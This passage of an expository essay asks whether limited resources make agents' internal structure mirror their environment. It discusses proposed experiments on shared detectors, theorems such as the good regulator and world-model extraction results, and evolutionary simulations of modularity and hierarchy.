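That test requires the researcher to propose a set of states, and Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot discover the right one automatically. Fine-tuning also alters the network, so a poor result could mean that the structure was present but hard to use for the new task. Still, the idea is easy to apply to the soldier. Suppose he learns to take cover, instead of freezing, when he sees a lone tank of a new type. If his behaviours share a tank detector, and learning the new response adjusted this detector, he should also flee, without further training, when the new type of tank appears with infantry.

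### Interventions

Changing one part of an agent can show whether the agent uses that part. In the orbit networks, a researcher could increase the force value that the probe finds and see whether the predicted path bends more sharply. If the path stays the same, the network contains the information but doesn't use it in that form.

Marstaller and colleagues describe fixing a node in their agents permanently at 0 or at 1. If neither setting affects fitness, the node does nothing useful. The Avida researchers did something similar with a program's instructions. Such interventions give more direct evidence about trigger reuse than any decoding score, because they can show that two behaviours depend on the same part.

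Interventions can mislead too. If the agent has a backup of a part, removing one copy has no effect, and the researcher may conclude that the part was useless. If a feature depends on several nodes, removing any one of them may do little harm, so the researcher has to remove them in groups. An intervention can also disrupt all of the agent's behaviour at once. Stopping a soldier's heart would stop him from reacting to a tank, but that wouldn't show that the heart detects tanks. The researcher therefore also needs to check behaviours that the intervention should leave intact.

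Mirroring also requires more than shared dependence, because two behaviours might share a part that only passes signals to the muscles. The shared part must respond to the element that the two situations have in common, and across the repertoire, which behaviours fail together must depend on which elements their situations share.

### An experiment on trigger reuse

A test of Thornton's argument should vary an agent's capacity and the structure of its environment independently. Suppose simulated soldiers live in a world with four important elements: tanks, infantry, artillery and cavalry. The soldiers need a different behaviour for each element alone and for each of the six pairs. As before, a detector takes 10 units of resources and a joining part takes 1. If we ignore the links that stop behaviours from conflicting, the ten behaviours take 166 units with separate detectors (40 + 6 × 21)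 and 46 with shared ones (40 + 6).

The comparison world also has four elements that each call for a behaviour on their own, and six pairs that call for another. But these pairs are made up of twelve further elements, each in only one pair. The agent needs 16 detectors and six joining parts, which again take 166 units, and none of them can be shared. Each of the twelve elements must sometimes appear without its partner, when the right response is to do nothing. Otherwise the agent could recognise a pair from just one of its members. To keep the worlds equally varied, the first should also contain twelve elements that never call for a response.

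The experimenter could vary the agent's capacity in each world. With 300 units and no penalty for using them, separate detectors fit easily, so any sharing must have a cause other than limited capacity, such as faster learning. With 100 units, an agent in the first world cannot perform all ten behaviours without sharing something, so it would be no surprise to find that successful agents share parts. The condition that best matches Thornton's claim gives the agent 300 units but applies a small penalty for each one it uses, which makes separate detectors possible but wasteful. The experimenter should also confirm, in separate runs, that the learning method can reach the shared design.

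After training, the experimenter looks for the part that responds to tanks, using only scenes with a lone tank, and settles on a candidate before testing it on pairs. The next step is to disable it. Let f be the resulting fall in correct freezing, g the fall in correct fleeing, and h the fall in a behaviour that has nothing to do with tanks, all in percentage points. A simple index of sharing is then

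(g − h)/(f − h)

If freezing falls by 90 points, fleeing by 80 and the unrelated behaviour by 10, the index is 70/80, or about 0.88. If fleeing falls by only 10, the index is zero. The index makes sense only if freezing falls much more than the unrelated behaviour, since otherwise the experimenter has not found the part that freezing depends on.

Disabling the freezing trigger separately would also distinguish the two ways in which the soldier might reuse his parts:

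| Part disabled | Separate tank detectors | Fleeing draws on the freezing trigger | Freezing and fleeing share a tank detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank detector used for freezing | Only freezing fails | Both fail | Both fail |
| Freezing trigger | Only freezing fails | Both fail | Only freezing fails |

The experimenter can then repeat the procedure for all four elements and all six pairs, 24 combinations in all. Each element belongs to three pairs, so mirroring predicts failure in 12 specific combinations and survival in the other 12. A vague resemblance between the agent's wiring and its environment would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

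A decoy such as the truck provides a second kind of evidence, because an error in a shared detector should affect both freezing and fleeing. But two separate detectors might both mistake the truck for a tank because they learned from the same tanks. A better test is to alter the detector used for freezing so that it also responds to haystacks, which never fooled the soldier before. If he now flees from haystacks when infantry are nearby, fleeing uses the same detector. If he freezes in front of haystacks but doesn't flee from them even then, fleeing has its own detector.

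Another useful test would be to change the world after training, so that the situation that calls for fleeing contains tanks and cavalry instead of tanks and infantry. The soldier should fail at first. Moving a single connection from the infantry detector to the cavalry detector should then let him succeed again, because his wiring would once more match the world.

If Thornton's argument is right, the index should rise in the first world when using units is penalized, the failures should follow the pairs, and the index should stay near zero in the comparison world. A high index in the comparison world would mean that damage was spreading in some general way, which would make the result from the first world hard to interpret. If sharing in the first world were just as common without the penalty, scarcity would not be its cause, even if the shared parts mirrored the world perfectly.

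Other results would count against the later steps of the argument. Agents might save units by sharing parts that don't correspond to any element of the environment, so that disabling one part disrupts a mix of unrelated behaviours. This is a real possibility because the smallest circuit for a task need not be unique or match the environment. With only 100 units, agents might also give up the less rewarding behaviours and use separate detectors for the rest. The most damaging result would be if agents kept separate detectors and accepted the penalty, even though the same learning method had found the shared design in other runs.

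## What has been proved about limits, competence and internal models?

An experiment on simulated soldiers can only show what those soldiers do, but several researchers have tried to prove that every agent of a certain kind must have an internal model. Some of their theorems assume economy, meaning that the agent does as well as possible and keeps nothing it doesn't need. Others assume only performance, such as the ability to achieve many different goals, and apply however wasteful the agent is. Thornton's argument depends on economy, but the theorems that assume only performance reach more specific conclusions about what an agent must know.

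### The good regulator theorem

The best-known claim of this kind comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to show that regulation requires a model. They thought this would give brain research a theoretical foundation, because it would mean that a brain must model its environment to keep its owner alive successfully and efficiently.

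In their set-up, a system is in some state s, the regulator makes a response r, and the two together determine an outcome z. One of their examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The state covers the bird and the gun, the response is what happens in the hunter's brain, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. They called a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible:

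H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Entropy is uncertainty in bits, so an optimal regulator makes the outcome as predictable as it can be. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes makes one response and sometimes another in the same state, and the two lead to different outcomes.
2. Making one of these responses slightly more often, and the other less often, would make the probabilities of the two outcomes more unequal. This lowers the entropy. For example, going from 60% and 40% to 65% and 35% lowers it from 0.97 to 0.93 bits.
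3. But an optimal regulator already has the lowest possible entropy, so all its responses in a given state must lead to the same outcome.
4. It can therefore drop all but one of them without affecting the outcomes. What remains is a fixed rule that assigns one response to each state, and Conant and Ashby called a regulator with such a rule a model of the system.

The word "simplest" in Conant and Ashby's theorem matters only in the last step. Suppose a tank crew fails to notice a soldier who freezes, whether he is standing or crouching. A soldier who sometimes stands and sometimes crouches does as well as one who always crouches, but he follows no fixed rule. Conant and Ashby conceded that such regulators are optimal without being models, and dismissed them as "unnecessarily complex". A regulator is simple in this sense if it doesn't vary its response needlessly. Even a regulator with a thousand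 redundant parts can meet this condition, so the theorem has little to do with capacity limits.

Their notion of a model is also very weak. A wire that passes on the state unchanged satisfies it, and so does a person who shuts the window whatever the weather, if that is optimal, because the rule may assign the same response to every state. Like a homomorphism, the rule can merge states, but it doesn't have to preserve any relations among them. The measure of success is also odd, because it rewards predictable outcomes even when they are bad. If the enemy always shoots a soldier, his outcome is perfectly predictable, so no regulator can achieve lower entropy.

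John Wentworth, a researcher who writes about the theory of agents, thought the paper's title and summary might be the most misleading he had seen in mathematics. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), he pointed out that the proof gives the regulator direct access to the state, so the regulator never has to infer it. The proof still works if the regulator receives only observations, provided these are enough to determine the state. The regulator's response then depends only on the state, as if it had reconstructed the state and then looked up what to do. But it may have gone directly from observations to responses, like a robot with a separate reflex for each sensor reading.

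Wentworth extended this to observations that leave the state uncertain by replacing entropy with expected utility, the average score an agent can expect. The agent should then respond in the same way to any two observations that give the same probabilities for the states. He was not sure whether this also holds for entropy. A later post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, covers the case where knowledge is imperfect and outcomes are partly random.

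### A memory limit and varied tasks

Wentworth then changed the problem so that the regulator has to store a model. The regulator first observes something and decides what to remember. Later it learns which task it faces and must choose a response using only its memory and the task.

For example, someone looks at the sky in the morning and then works all day in a windowless room. In the evening, they may have to decide whether to take an umbrella, which is worthwhile if the chance of rain is above 50%, or whether to hang out the laundry, which is worthwhile if it is below 20%.

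| Morning sky | Chance of rain | Take the umbrella? | Hang out the laundry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 10% | No | Yes |
| Hazy | 30% | No | No |
| Red | 30% | No | No |
| Black | 80% | Yes | No |

If only the umbrella ever matters, the person just needs to remember whether the sky was black. If either question may come up, the person needs three memories (clear, black, and hazy or red), one for each chance of rain.

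Wentworth proved that an agent's memory must match its probabilities over the states of its environment, though it can encode them in any way, if four conditions hold. The agent must respond optimally, information must arrive in two stages, the agent must store as little information as possible, and the later tasks must be varied enough. "Varied enough" means that whenever two observations imply different probabilities for the states, at least one possible task calls for different responses, so the agent must remember which observation it made. If two observations imply the same probabilities, the best responses are the same in every task, and remembering the difference would waste memory.

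Unlike Conant and Ashby's theorem, this one depends on the limit on memory. Without the limit, the person could remember a picture of the whole sky and never form anything that corresponds to the chance of rain. The result also agrees with the earlier finding that an agent copies only as much of its environment as its repertoire requires.

It provides only partial support for trigger reuse, though. The umbrella and the laundry do draw on the same stored information, much as freezing and fleeing can draw on one tank detector. But Wentworth's limit applies to the amount of information and not to the number of parts. If the person writes "black sky" in two notebooks, one for umbrellas and one for laundry, the notebooks together contain no more information than either alone:

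H(M, M) = H(M)

An agent with a duplicate memory for every task can therefore satisfy all four conditions, even though Thornton expected scarcity to remove such duplicates. The theorem also doesn't cover agents with too little memory to respond optimally.

### The smallest perfect predictor

One can ask how much of the past an agent needs to predict the future as well as possible, rather than what it needs for a set of tasks. James Crutchfield and Cosma Shalizi answered this question in computational mechanics, a theory of how processes store and transform information. In *Requisite Complexity*, Crutchfield uses advances in this field to reassess Conant and Ashby's article.

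The idea is to merge all pasts that lead to the same predictions. Two pasts h and h′ belong to the same causal state if

Pr(future | h) = Pr(future | h′)

The causal states make up the smallest memory that predicts as well as the entire past does.

Suppose a museum guard watches a door through which visitors enter only in couples, one partner at a time. At each moment when no couple is halfway through, there is a 50% chance that the first partner of a new couple enters and a 50% chance that nobody does. The second partner always follows at the next moment. The guard cannot tell first partners from second ones by looking.

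There are many possible pasts but only two causal states. Either the last couple is complete, and the chance that someone comes in next is 50%, or a partner is still outside, and the chance is 100%. To know which state applies, the guard has to track whether the number of people who have come in since the last empty moment is even or odd. Remembering the last ten moments is not always enough, because someone may have come in at all ten.

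| What the guard remembers | Internal states | Uncertainty about the next moment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.92 bits |
| Whether someone came in at the last moment | 2 | 0.87 bits |
| Whether a partner is still outside | 2 | 0.67 bits |

The last two guards have the same amount of memory, but the one whose memory matches the state of the doorway predicts much better. Its memory also changes state when the doorway does. When a first partner arrives, both go from "complete" to "partner outside", and when the second arrives, both go back. This is a stronger kind of mirroring than any in the good regulator theorem.

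But the match can break down if memory is smaller still. Suppose the visitors come in groups of three, with everything else unchanged. There are now three causal states, for zero, one or two people of the current group inside. A guard with only two internal states would do best to merge the last two, since someone is certain to come in next in both cases. But the guard could not keep the merged memory up to date, because the next arrival completes the group only if two people were already inside, and the merged memory doesn't record whether there were one or two.

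Of the sixteen fixed rules for updating a two-state memory, the best records only whether someone came in at the most recent moment. It leaves an uncertainty of 0.74 bits, compared with 0.5 for the full three-state memory. A complete group can occur with either memory state, so this memory is not a coarser copy of the doorway. A moderate limit on memory thus removes irrelevant detail and leaves the causal states, while a stricter limit may favour a memory that doesn't match them at all.

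The causal states also depend on what the agent does. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that resembles a coin in a closed box. The agent can shake the box or leave it alone, and after either action a sensor reports heads or tails. If the sensor is wrong 20% of the time, one report of heads after a shake makes heads 80% likely. A second report of heads without another shake raises this to 94%, and a third to 98.5%. Infinitely many different probabilities can arise this way, so a model that covers every possible series of actions needs infinitely many causal states.

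Suppose the agent never leaves the box alone more than twice in a row. Then the probability of heads can take only seven values, and a finite model describes the whole interaction between the agent and the box. Baltieri and colleagues warn that a compact structure inside a trained agent may model the agent's interaction with its environment rather than the environment itself. Such a model could predict events well as long as the agent keeps its habits, but fail to predict what would happen after ten moments without a shake. Other researchers have looked for states of this kind inside transformers.

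For trigger reuse, causal states determine which situations a memory must distinguish, but not which of its parts distinguish them. The guard who watches groups of three needs at least two on-off parts to store three states. One part could be on when the group is incomplete, or each part could be on in a different pair of states. Both memories would work equally well, so the theory gives no reason to expect a separate detector for each feature of the environment.

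### When information about the goal is scarce

An agent with plenty of memory may still be unable to use every detail of its current goal each time it acts. The computer scientist Sander van Dijk studied agents in which only a limited amount of information about the goal can reach the part that selects actions. He found that tightening this limit leads to sub-goals, which are intermediate places the agent heads for on the way to many different goals, and to abstractions that group parts of the environment together.

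The dog's house shows why this might happen. Suppose the dog is in the study and wants to reach one of eight equally likely places, four in the kitchen and four in the bedroom, and both rooms open off the hall. Identifying the place takes 3 bits. But in the study the dog needs no information about the goal, because every route starts by going to the hall. In the hall it needs 1 bit to choose between the kitchen and the bedroom, and inside the room it needs 2 more. A channel that carries 2 bits at a time is therefore enough. If the eight places were in different directions in one large open space, the dog would need all 3 bits at the first step.

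If the channel carried only 1 bit, the dog could no longer go directly to each of the four places in the kitchen. It might first walk to a spot near two of them and then choose between those two. That spot would be a sub-goal only because of the limit, whereas even a dog with unlimited resources has to go through the hall.

Of the results that assume economy, this one comes closest to showing trigger reuse. Behaviours with different goals share their first stages, and these shared stages follow the layout of the house. But only the behaviour is shown to be shared, because the limit again applies to bits, not to internal parts. A dog could have eight separate internal triggers for walking to the hall, one for each destination, and its behaviour would look the same.

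### How to extract a model from a policy

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked what an agent must know if it can achieve a wide range of goals. They made no assumption about economy. They defined a world model as an estimate, for every state s and action a, of the probability P that each possible state s′ comes next.

The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. The agent can get from any state to any other and has at least two actions, and the probabilities don't change over time. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the hall, opening the kitchen door and returning, or a choice among several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to a given depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the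 best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Given such an agent, a researcher can work out the probabilities from its policy, the rule that determines its action for each goal and history. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 70% of the time. The researcher doesn't know this and never watches the door. Instead, the researcher asks the robot to push the door ten times, returning to its starting position after each attempt, and offers it two ways to succeed. Either the door must open at most r times or it must open more than r times, and the robot's first action commits it to one of these. The researcher then varies r:

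| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | What an optimal robot chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most 8 |

The switch between 6 and 7 shows that the probability lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. More attempts narrow this range. A robot that isn't optimal may switch at a slightly different point, but if it made the wrong choice when one option was much better, its failure rate would be too high.

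Richens and colleagues proved that the error of the extracted probability P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the door, with δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the bound is about 0.07. The bound is the same for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 901, so deeper goals can compensate for poor performance. But the bound is weak for rare events. If the true probability is 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.005, five times the probability, so the agent may not know even roughly how likely the event is.

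This conclusion does not apply to an agent with only immediate goals. If the robot's only goal is for the door to open at the next moment, it only has to know whether pushing works better than pulling. It behaves the same way whether pushing succeeds 70% or 90% of the time, as long as pulling is worse. Richens and colleagues proved that even an optimal policy for goals about the next state provides no useful bound on the probabilities. Much of the evidence against internal models concerns tasks of roughly this kind. Allen's lowest layer, for instance, only had to move away from whatever was near.

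The researchers also tested a simplified extraction method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random actions, giving some agents more experience than others. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The extracted probabilities were still close to the true ones on average, and were more accurate for agents that could handle deeper goals.

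The theorem shows what information a policy contains, but Richens and colleagues state that it does not show whether the agent uses a model, for example to plan. A list of probabilities for the next state can also lack much of what people usually want from a model, such as information about cause and effect. If tanks and infantry tend to appear together, the list doesn't show whether the tanks bring the infantry or the reverse. Richens and a colleague had earlier shown that an agent must learn causal relations if it has to adapt to sufficiently many changes in its environment. Adapting to those changes is more demanding than handling new goals in an unchanging environment.

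### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem covers only agents that always make the same choice in the same circumstances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this restriction, provided that δ is below 1/2. The proof needs some such condition because a robot can achieve at least half the best possible success rate without any information about the door. If it tosses a coin to choose between "at most r" and "more than r", it succeeds half the time for every r, because one of the two always comes true.

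With n attempts and goals of depth 2n + 1, the bound for agents that choose at random is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P)L / n ) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = log( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

For the door, with δ = 0.1 and 100 attempts, this is about 0.07, compared with about 0.05 from the original bound at the same depth. Randomness makes the agent's knowledge harder to extract but does not remove the need for it. Cifuentes also extended the theorem to partially observed environments and showed that a much smaller set of goals is enough.

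Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, weakened the assumption about performance. The agent may fail badly at some goals as long as it does well on average. Its regret is the fraction of the best possible success rate that it loses. For a choice between two options with success rates u and v, an agent that picks the worse one with probability w has a regret of

δ = w · |u − v| / max(u, v)

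If the options succeed 80% and 20% of the time, picking the worse one in a tenth of cases gives a regret of 0.075. If they succeed 51% and 49% of the time, the same mistakes give a regret of only 0.004. Low regret is therefore evidence of knowledge only when one option is clearly better, and Nayebi's proof relies on such cases. The resulting bound on the average error is the sum of a term that shrinks as goals get deeper and a term proportional to the average regret. The second term doesn't shrink with depth, so deeper goals can't fully compensate for failures, although they can in the theorem of Richens and colleagues.

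Nayebi also considered agents that cannot observe the whole state. Suppose the dog is in the study and cannot see whether its bowl has water. It has heard someone fill the bowl on some days but not others. If its choices depend on whether the bowl is more likely to have water or not, and it chooses well, its memory must differ between the two cases. More generally, an agent with low regret must remember differences between histories that lead to clearly different predictions on the tasks it faces. This resembles the definition of causal states, but here the need for memory follows from performance, and the agent may also remember any number of useless details.

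Two further results bear more directly on an agent's internal structure. Nayebi's theorems imply that when tasks fall into separate blocks, the information an agent holds is modular. And if two agents have almost no regret and also satisfy assumptions about minimality, their internal states must encode the same decision-relevant distinctions, up to a reversible recoding. These results show that the set of tasks affects internal structure, as Thornton thought. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make a distinction its goals never test.

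Recoding is a problem for trigger reuse, however. One soldier could have an internal part that is on when a tank is present and a second part that is on when infantry are present. Another soldier could have the same first part, but a second part that is on when a tank or infantry are present, but not both. Both arrangements distinguish the same four situations, and either can be converted into the other without loss, yet only the first soldier has an infantry detector that attacking and fleeing could share.

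### Models that an observer can attribute

The theorems so far exempt or exclude many simple controllers. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) covered all of them in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* by changing what it means to have a model. An observer chooses a set of good states, which may concern the environment, the agent or both. The agent is a good regulator if, from some starting conditions, it and its environment stay in this set forever. Virgo and colleagues proved that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as it receives new information.

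A thermostat in a room makes this concrete. The temperature rises by one degree per minute when the heating is on and falls by one degree when it is off. The thermostat turns the heating on at 19° and off at 21°, and changes nothing at 20°. If it starts at 19° with the heating on, it goes through four combinations in a fixed cycle: on at 19°, on at 20°, off at 21° and off at 20°. The observer lists the temperatures that occur with each internal state and treats the list as a belief:

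| State of the thermostat | Temperatures that occur with it | Belief that the observer attributes |
|---|---|---|
| On | 19°, 20° | It is 19° or 20° |
| Off | 20°, 21° | It is 20° or 21° |

These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knows that it is 19° or 20° and that the heating is on can infer that it will soon be 20° or 21°. If the sensor then reads 21°, they conclude that it is 21°. The thermostat switches off, and its new belief, "20° or 21°", is correct but less precise. The theorem allows this loss of precision, which Virgo and colleagues call forgetting. It also doesn't require the controller to observe everything it controls, as an earlier theorem by some of the same researchers did.

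The theorem applies so widely because it allows trivial models. A doorstop keeps a door open and has only one internal state. The observer can attribute to it the constant belief that the door is somewhere it should be, but this adds nothing to a description of it. A detective is at the other extreme, since each clue changes what the detective does next and the attributed beliefs change accordingly. Virgo and colleagues think that many robots and animals lie between the two. They also stress that the observer chooses the good set and the interpretation, and that many interpretations are usually valid.

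This result is compatible with Brooks's view that his robots needed no central description of the world, because an observer can attribute a model to a robot whether or not its builder put one in. It does not support trigger reuse, because each belief belongs to a whole internal state. The observer would attribute the same beliefs to the thermostat whether its two states depended on one switch or on a hundred duplicate switches.

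### A model in separate reflexes

The same gap exists in the extraction theorems, even though they recover an accurate, nontrivial model. Suppose an engineer gives the robot eleven reflexes for the stiff door, one for each value of r from 0 to 10. Each has its own trigger and starts one of the two plans. A researcher who tests the values in order finds that the robot switches plans between 6 and 7, and recovers the probability from that. But no part of the robot represents the probability, and disabling one reflex leaves the other ten intact. Tests on internal parts would show no sharing between the reflexes, although the policy contains the model.

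This design is hard to sustain when memory is limited. The experimental environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. With 100 attempts, each probability requires 101 reflexes, so the agent must store 202,000 one-bit choices. Storing the probabilities to the nearest hundredth takes only about 14,000 bits. The 202,000 choices cover only the goals used in the extraction, and Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. An agent with limited memory that handles most of them therefore has to calculate its responses from something more compact.

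Competence and scarcity together make a better argument for internal models than either does alone. But they still don't imply Thornton's arrangement, because the extraction theorems treat each state as having no parts. In them, "tank", "infantry" and "tank with infantry" are three different states, and a list of probabilities need not reflect that the third consists of the other two.

Whether limited memory favours a model with separate parts depends on the environment. Ten elements that can each be present or absent give 1,024 states, and a complete list of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, or staying put, has more than a million entries for each action. If each element changes independently of the others, 20 probabilities per action are enough, two for each element, giving the chance that it will be present next if it is present now and if it is absent now.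 An agent with limited memory then has a strong reason to represent the elements separately, and many behaviours could use the same ten detectors. If the elements all affect one another, a model with separate parts may be no smaller than the complete list.

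## What has evolution produced under limits, in simulation and in organisms?

Experiments can also test whether limited resources favour separate internal parts. In simulated evolution, researchers can change the environment or the penalty for each connection and keep everything else the same. Several such experiments measured modularity, the extent to which a network's nodes fall into groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups. A modular network need not mirror its environment. The circuit that pairs each kitchen lamp with a hall lamp is as modular as the one that works room by room, but its groups don't match the rooms. So it also matters whether each group deals with one part of the task.

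### Goals that change but keep their parts

Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs*, evolved four-input circuits built from NAND gates. Suppose the museum guard now watches two doors, and something is wrong at a door when the person there has a uniform or a badge but not both (an exclusive-or). One goal was to sound an alarm when something was wrong at both doors, and the other was to sound it when something was wrong at at least one door. In some runs the goal stayed the same, and in others it switched between the two every 20 generations.

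Under a fixed goal, evolution found circuits that worked but were not modular. Under alternating goals, it produced circuits whose modules matched the parts of the task, with one for each exclusive-or and a third that combined their results. If each exclusive-or uses the four-gate design, only the third module has to change when the goal does, from two NAND gates for "both" to three for "either". A non-modular circuit may need changes throughout, and its descendants fall behind each time the goal switches.

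Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, followed this up with a model simple enough to solve exactly. They wanted to explain why modules appear when successive goals share the same sub-problems, and why evolution is then much faster than under a constant goal. A small example conveys the idea. Suppose a cell should increase its production of a digestive enzyme by exactly as much as the sugar around it increases. It responds to both sugar and temperature:

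change in enzyme = a × (change in sugar) + b × (change in temperature)

In the first season, sugar rises by 1 whenever the temperature rises by 1, so any cell with a + b = 1 does well. In the second, sugar rises by 1 whenever the temperature falls by 1, so the cell needs a − b = 1.

| a and b | Correct in the first season | Correct in the second season | Links used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
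| 0 and 1 | Yes | No | 1 |
| ½ and ½ | Yes | No | 2 |

A cell that lives only in the first season can have any of these designs. If the seasons alternate, only the design that ignores temperature always works, and it is also the one whose wiring matches the task.

Resources were no scarcer in Kashtan and Alon's alternating runs than in the fixed ones, so the variation in the environment caused the match. As with the lamps, a larger repertoire left fewer possible internal arrangements, though here the repertoire was spread over time.

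Alternating between targets doesn't always produce modularity. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) simulated gene networks in which a contest between host and parasite kept switching the target pattern of activity. Modularity did not increase for any combination of settings. The whole target changed each time, leaving no stable part to preserve, which may be one reason, but modularity still did not evolve when only half of the genes took part in the contest. An earlier simulation by other researchers had produced modules using two partly overlapping targets, but it also differed in several other ways, including how it represented gene activity and whether selection applied the targets in turn or together.

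### A price on connections

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved networks that had to detect whether there was an object on both sides of an artificial retina. The retina had eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. A network can solve this task by checking each side separately and then combining the answers. According to the 2024 review *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, selection for performance alone produced networks that were not modular and that adapted slowly to new environments. Adding selection for fewer connections was enough to produce modules, even though the goal never changed.

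Clune and colleagues also checked what the modules did. In more than half of the runs with a penalty on connections, the best way to divide the network into two groups put the left inputs in one and the right inputs in the other. This never happened without the penalty. So scarcity caused this division here, and in many runs the division matched the structure of the environment.

The enzyme example suggests why the match also depends on the environment. A penalty on each link rules out the cell that uses both links, but it doesn't favor either of the two cells with one link. If sugar and warmth always arrive together, evolution may well keep the link to temperature. On the retina, an object can appear on one side without one appearing on the other, so a network that drops the wrong connections makes mistakes. The penalty removes whatever the task doesn't require, and the remaining structure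 matches the environment only if a mismatch would cause mistakes in that environment.

Modules also differ from the shared triggers in Thornton's argument. The soldier who has a separate set of detectors for each behaviour would score very high on modularity, because his internal parts fall into groups with no connections between them. The soldier who uses one tank detector for both freezing and fleeing needs connections across those groups, so he would score lower. The retina task has only one output, so it can show that a penalty on connections separates the two sub-problems, but not that the penalty makes behaviours share parts.

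Hierarchy is closer to what Thornton had in mind, since in a hierarchy larger modules consist of smaller ones. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016) tested whether the penalty on connections also produces hierarchy. Networks that evolved without the penalty did not become hierarchical, even when the task was hierarchical. Networks that evolved with it became both modular and hierarchical, performed better overall and adapted faster to new environments. Hierarchy helped them adapt even after the researchers controlled for modularity.

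This result supports Thornton more directly than the others because the hierarchical task alone was not enough to produce hierarchical networks. However, the result probably depends on how the networks changed. The deep networks in the random hierarchy model needed no penalty on connections, but they learned by gradual adjustment and already had a layer for each level. A network can also be hierarchical without having a part for each sub-problem, so a high score for hierarchy is weaker evidence of mirroring than the comparison of left and right inputs.

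Scarcity plays a smaller role in other simulations. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity in gene regulatory networks* (2018) selected networks of genes for one pattern of activity for 2,000 generations, then for two patterns for another 8,000. Sparseness, or having few of the possible connections, amplified the increase in modularity that other mechanisms produced. Random disturbances to the genes' starting states had much the same effect. A possible reason is that an unwanted connection between two modules does harm only in certain states, and disturbances make those states more common, so selection can remove the connection. If so, penalizing connections would be one of several ways to help selection remove useless ones.

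Sparse networks don't necessarily require a penalty on connections. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, in *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, considered how mutations change the strength of connections. A mutation that multiplies a connection's strength, instead of adding to it, can hardly revive a connection that has shrunk to almost nothing. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* (2009) lists other possible causes of modularity, such as gene duplication, which can produce modules as a side effect. Modules in an organism are therefore poor evidence that its ancestors were short of resources.

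Wiring uses limited resources in real brains, and a popular hypothesis is that this explains how brain regions connect. *Constraints and spandrels of interareal connectomes* (2016) tested this with maps of the connections between brain areas. Realistic limits on wiring were not enough to reproduce the modules in these maps. The hierarchy of modules was a by-product of having modules and hubs (areas with unusually many connections), so it may not need a separate explanation. The simulations still show what a penalty on connections can do, but these findings are a reason not to assume that it had the same effect in brains.

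### A fixed number of nodes

The price on connections made networks split into separate groups. A small fixed number of nodes seems to have the opposite effect. Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, evolved small networks of logic gates on a block-catching task like the one that Marstaller and colleagues used, and varied how difficult it was. (An animat is a simulated animal.)

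In environments that required more memory, animats (simulated organisms) evolved networks with more "concepts" and greater integration, according to *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change* (Albantakis and Tononi, 2015). In integrated information theory, a concept is a group of one or more nodes whose joint state gives information about the network's past and future that the nodes do not give separately. Integration is the degree to which the whole network does more than its parts would do if someone cut the connections between them. Integrated animats also outperformed modular ones, because they could fit more mechanisms into the same number of nodes and connections.

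A network that is short of nodes can plausibly gain by using each node in several groups at once. Four internal nodes can form 15 different groups, counting single nodes, pairs, triples and all four. If the nodes are split into two separate modules of two, only six of these groups lie within a single module. The other nine span both modules, so they cannot be concepts.

This has mixed implications for Thornton's argument. A node that belongs to several mechanisms is reused because nodes are scarce. But overlapping use makes it less likely that any single node corresponds to one thing in the environment, and integration measures how unified a network is, regardless of what its parts respond to. Two networks can also solve the same task in different ways. For their next experiment, Albantakis and Tononi selected both integrated and modular animats that had adapted perfectly to the same environment.

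The animat experiments don't isolate the effect of scarcity either, because they varied the difficulty of the task. A proper test would keep the task the same, vary the number of nodes, and check whether integration falls as nodes become plentiful. *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats in groups* (2020) comes closer, since it varied the animats' architecture. It found that more sensors allow reliable performance, but this doesn't show whether the animats' internal structure matched their environment.

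### Bacteria that prepare for what comes next

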